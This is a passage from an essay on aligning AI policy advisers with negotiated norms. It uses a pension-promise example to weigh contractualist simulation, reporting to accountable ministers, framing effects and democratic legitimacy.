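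In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend aligning AI systems with norms that the people affected have negotiated for each system's role. They doubt that everyone will ever agree on a single scale for ranking outcomes, and think agreement on norms is much more likely. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories. Adding up these preferences favours the model, but a contractualist might give copyright holders a veto. Giving pensioners a veto would make the adviser similar to the one with fixed constraints, though other people might reasonably reject that veto in an emergency.

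People often can't negotiate every case, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept norms that people would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI could work these out. The paper treats rules as stored agreements that take little effort to apply and are usually right. When a case is unusual and the stakes are high, the AI simulates a negotiation to find out whether the people affected would accept an exception. For example, a town might ban noise after 10 pm, but nobody needs the ban on New Year's Eve if all the neighbours are invited to the party and have agreed to it.

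Levine and colleagues tested the approach on 240 dilemmas that an AI agent might face. Half were easy cases in which following the rule was right. In the other half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it normally protected. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases but poorly on the others. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but produced the longest answers, and models told to choose between the two methods balanced accuracy and effort. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the right answers themselves, so the results are better evidence that models can apply the approach than that the approach is correct.

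A pension cut is harder than any of these cases because breaking the rule harms the person it protects. The result of a simulated negotiation would also depend on its starting point. Suppose a worker's contributions are worth 100 to the government and cost her 40. One formula that Levine and colleagues use for the ideal agreement maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Applied before she has contributed, it gives her a pension worth 70, which leaves each side 30 better off.

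After she has contributed, the government already has its 100. If the simulation is set up so that the promise has lapsed, the government can only lose by paying her, so no agreement to pay her would benefit both sides. If it is set up so that the promise still stands, the government has to offer her something in return for any change. Whoever sets up the simulation therefore largely decides whether she gets her pension.

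### Reporting a breach and leaving the choice to officials

A ministry doesn't have to let its adviser decide among these objectives. *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), the MINT research group's summary of an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, gives a reason for caution. Developers mostly give models their values through crowdsourcing, human feedback or a written constitution. Schuster and Kilov argue that when reasonable people disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives a model's answer enough justification or political legitimacy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that when options are hard to compare, a good assistant should help people make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best.

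In the pension case, the adviser could first identify the promise and the 400,000 people who paid into the scheme because of it, and note that 250,000 of them are now too old to make up for a cut. It could then report that a cut in ordinary times would gain 10 but probably lose 6 through reduced trust, with a range for each estimate. It could separately report that workers' saving and contributions would have been worth 30 less if they had known about the cut from the start. The minister would decide, and would answer to parliament for the decision.

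The report shouldn't add the 6 and the 30. Workers who had been certain of the cut would have had no trust to lose, so the government could never suffer both losses in full. Keeping the figures separate also lets a minister who rejects policy ranking ignore the 30 and still consider the 6.

*Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers responding to new AI systems, includes a procedure that would also suit pension decisions. Officials keep a formal record of how they applied their decision rules, including any dissenting views, and publish a summary. Workers could then check whether a government that claimed an emergency exception had used it only in emergencies.

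This arrangement gives the decision to someone accountable, but it doesn't remove time inconsistency. A minister who re-optimises will still make the cut in ordinary times. Publishing the report might help by making a breach more visible. If publication increased the loss of trust from 6 to 12, the minister would do better to keep the promise in ordinary times but would still do better to make the cut in an emergency. Any loss of trust between 10 and 200 would have this effect.

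### Value judgements in the presentation

An adviser that makes no recommendation can still influence the decision by how it presents the facts. "Net gain: 4" and "Gain: 10; cost if workers had known: 30" describe the same cut, but a busy minister may react to them differently. Its report might describe the pensioners individually but the poor families only as a total. Even the word "breach" suggests that the government would be doing something wrong.

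*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter. It assessed combinations of policies for reducing the harms of generative AI in the media, based on the policies' effect on harm, experts' cost estimates and the public's priorities. The suggested combination had more policies when reducing harm had the most weight, and only one or two when all three had equal weight. Some policies appeared consistently across the weightings. The emergency cut is similarly robust, because only the adviser with fixed constraints rejects it.

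*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents a tool for comparing AI policies. It raises the question of whether policy analysis can be value-neutral and includes a warning that quantitative systems can obscure trade-offs. Value-neutral analysis probably isn't possible in the pension case, because the adviser has to decide whether to mention the 30, and either choice suggests a view about whether past reliance matters.

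The adviser can make this judgement easier to see by reporting the weights at which the answer changes, so that the minister can decide how much weight to give the 30. Leaving aside lost trust, a cut in ordinary times is worthwhile only if the 30 gets less than a third of the weight of future welfare. Keeping the promise in an emergency would require giving the 30 more than 6.7 times the weight of future welfare.

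They don't remove every hidden judgement, since somebody still had to estimate the 30 and decide that the original offer was a commitment. The ministry could let groups representing pensioners and poor families challenge the draft before the minister sees it. That would slow an emergency response but should be feasible for an ordinary budget.

### When voters want the cut

Suppose a party wins an election on a promise to cut the pension and spend the money on poor families. If the adviser resists the cut because of an offer made thirty years earlier, it seems to favour a past government over today's voters. This objection applies less to an adviser that only reports the consequences, because the minister can still make the cut. It applies much more to an adviser that controls payments, or one whose hidden weights shape every option that reaches the minister.

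An adviser that ignores old promises isn't neutral between voters either. The people who elected the government thirty years ago may have wanted a promise that would last, and many who relied on it still vote. The winning party's election pledge is also a promise, so an adviser that treated every promise as a fixed constraint would face two constraints and be unable to satisfy both. The workers' claim is stronger in one respect, because they can't take back thirty years of contributions, whereas voters can punish a broken pledge at the next election.

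Someone also has to control the rules that the adviser follows. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge would have too much power if they could change how every law-following agent interpreted the law. They suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. A government that gave its adviser a register of promises would need a similar safeguard, because whoever edited the register could protect a favoured group from the results of every later election.

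Parliament can give voters more say without weakening the promise by settling the exceptions when it creates a pension scheme. Workers can then take those exceptions into account before they contribute. If a newly elected government still wants to cut what people have already earned, it can ask parliament to pass a law, with the adviser's report published before the vote.
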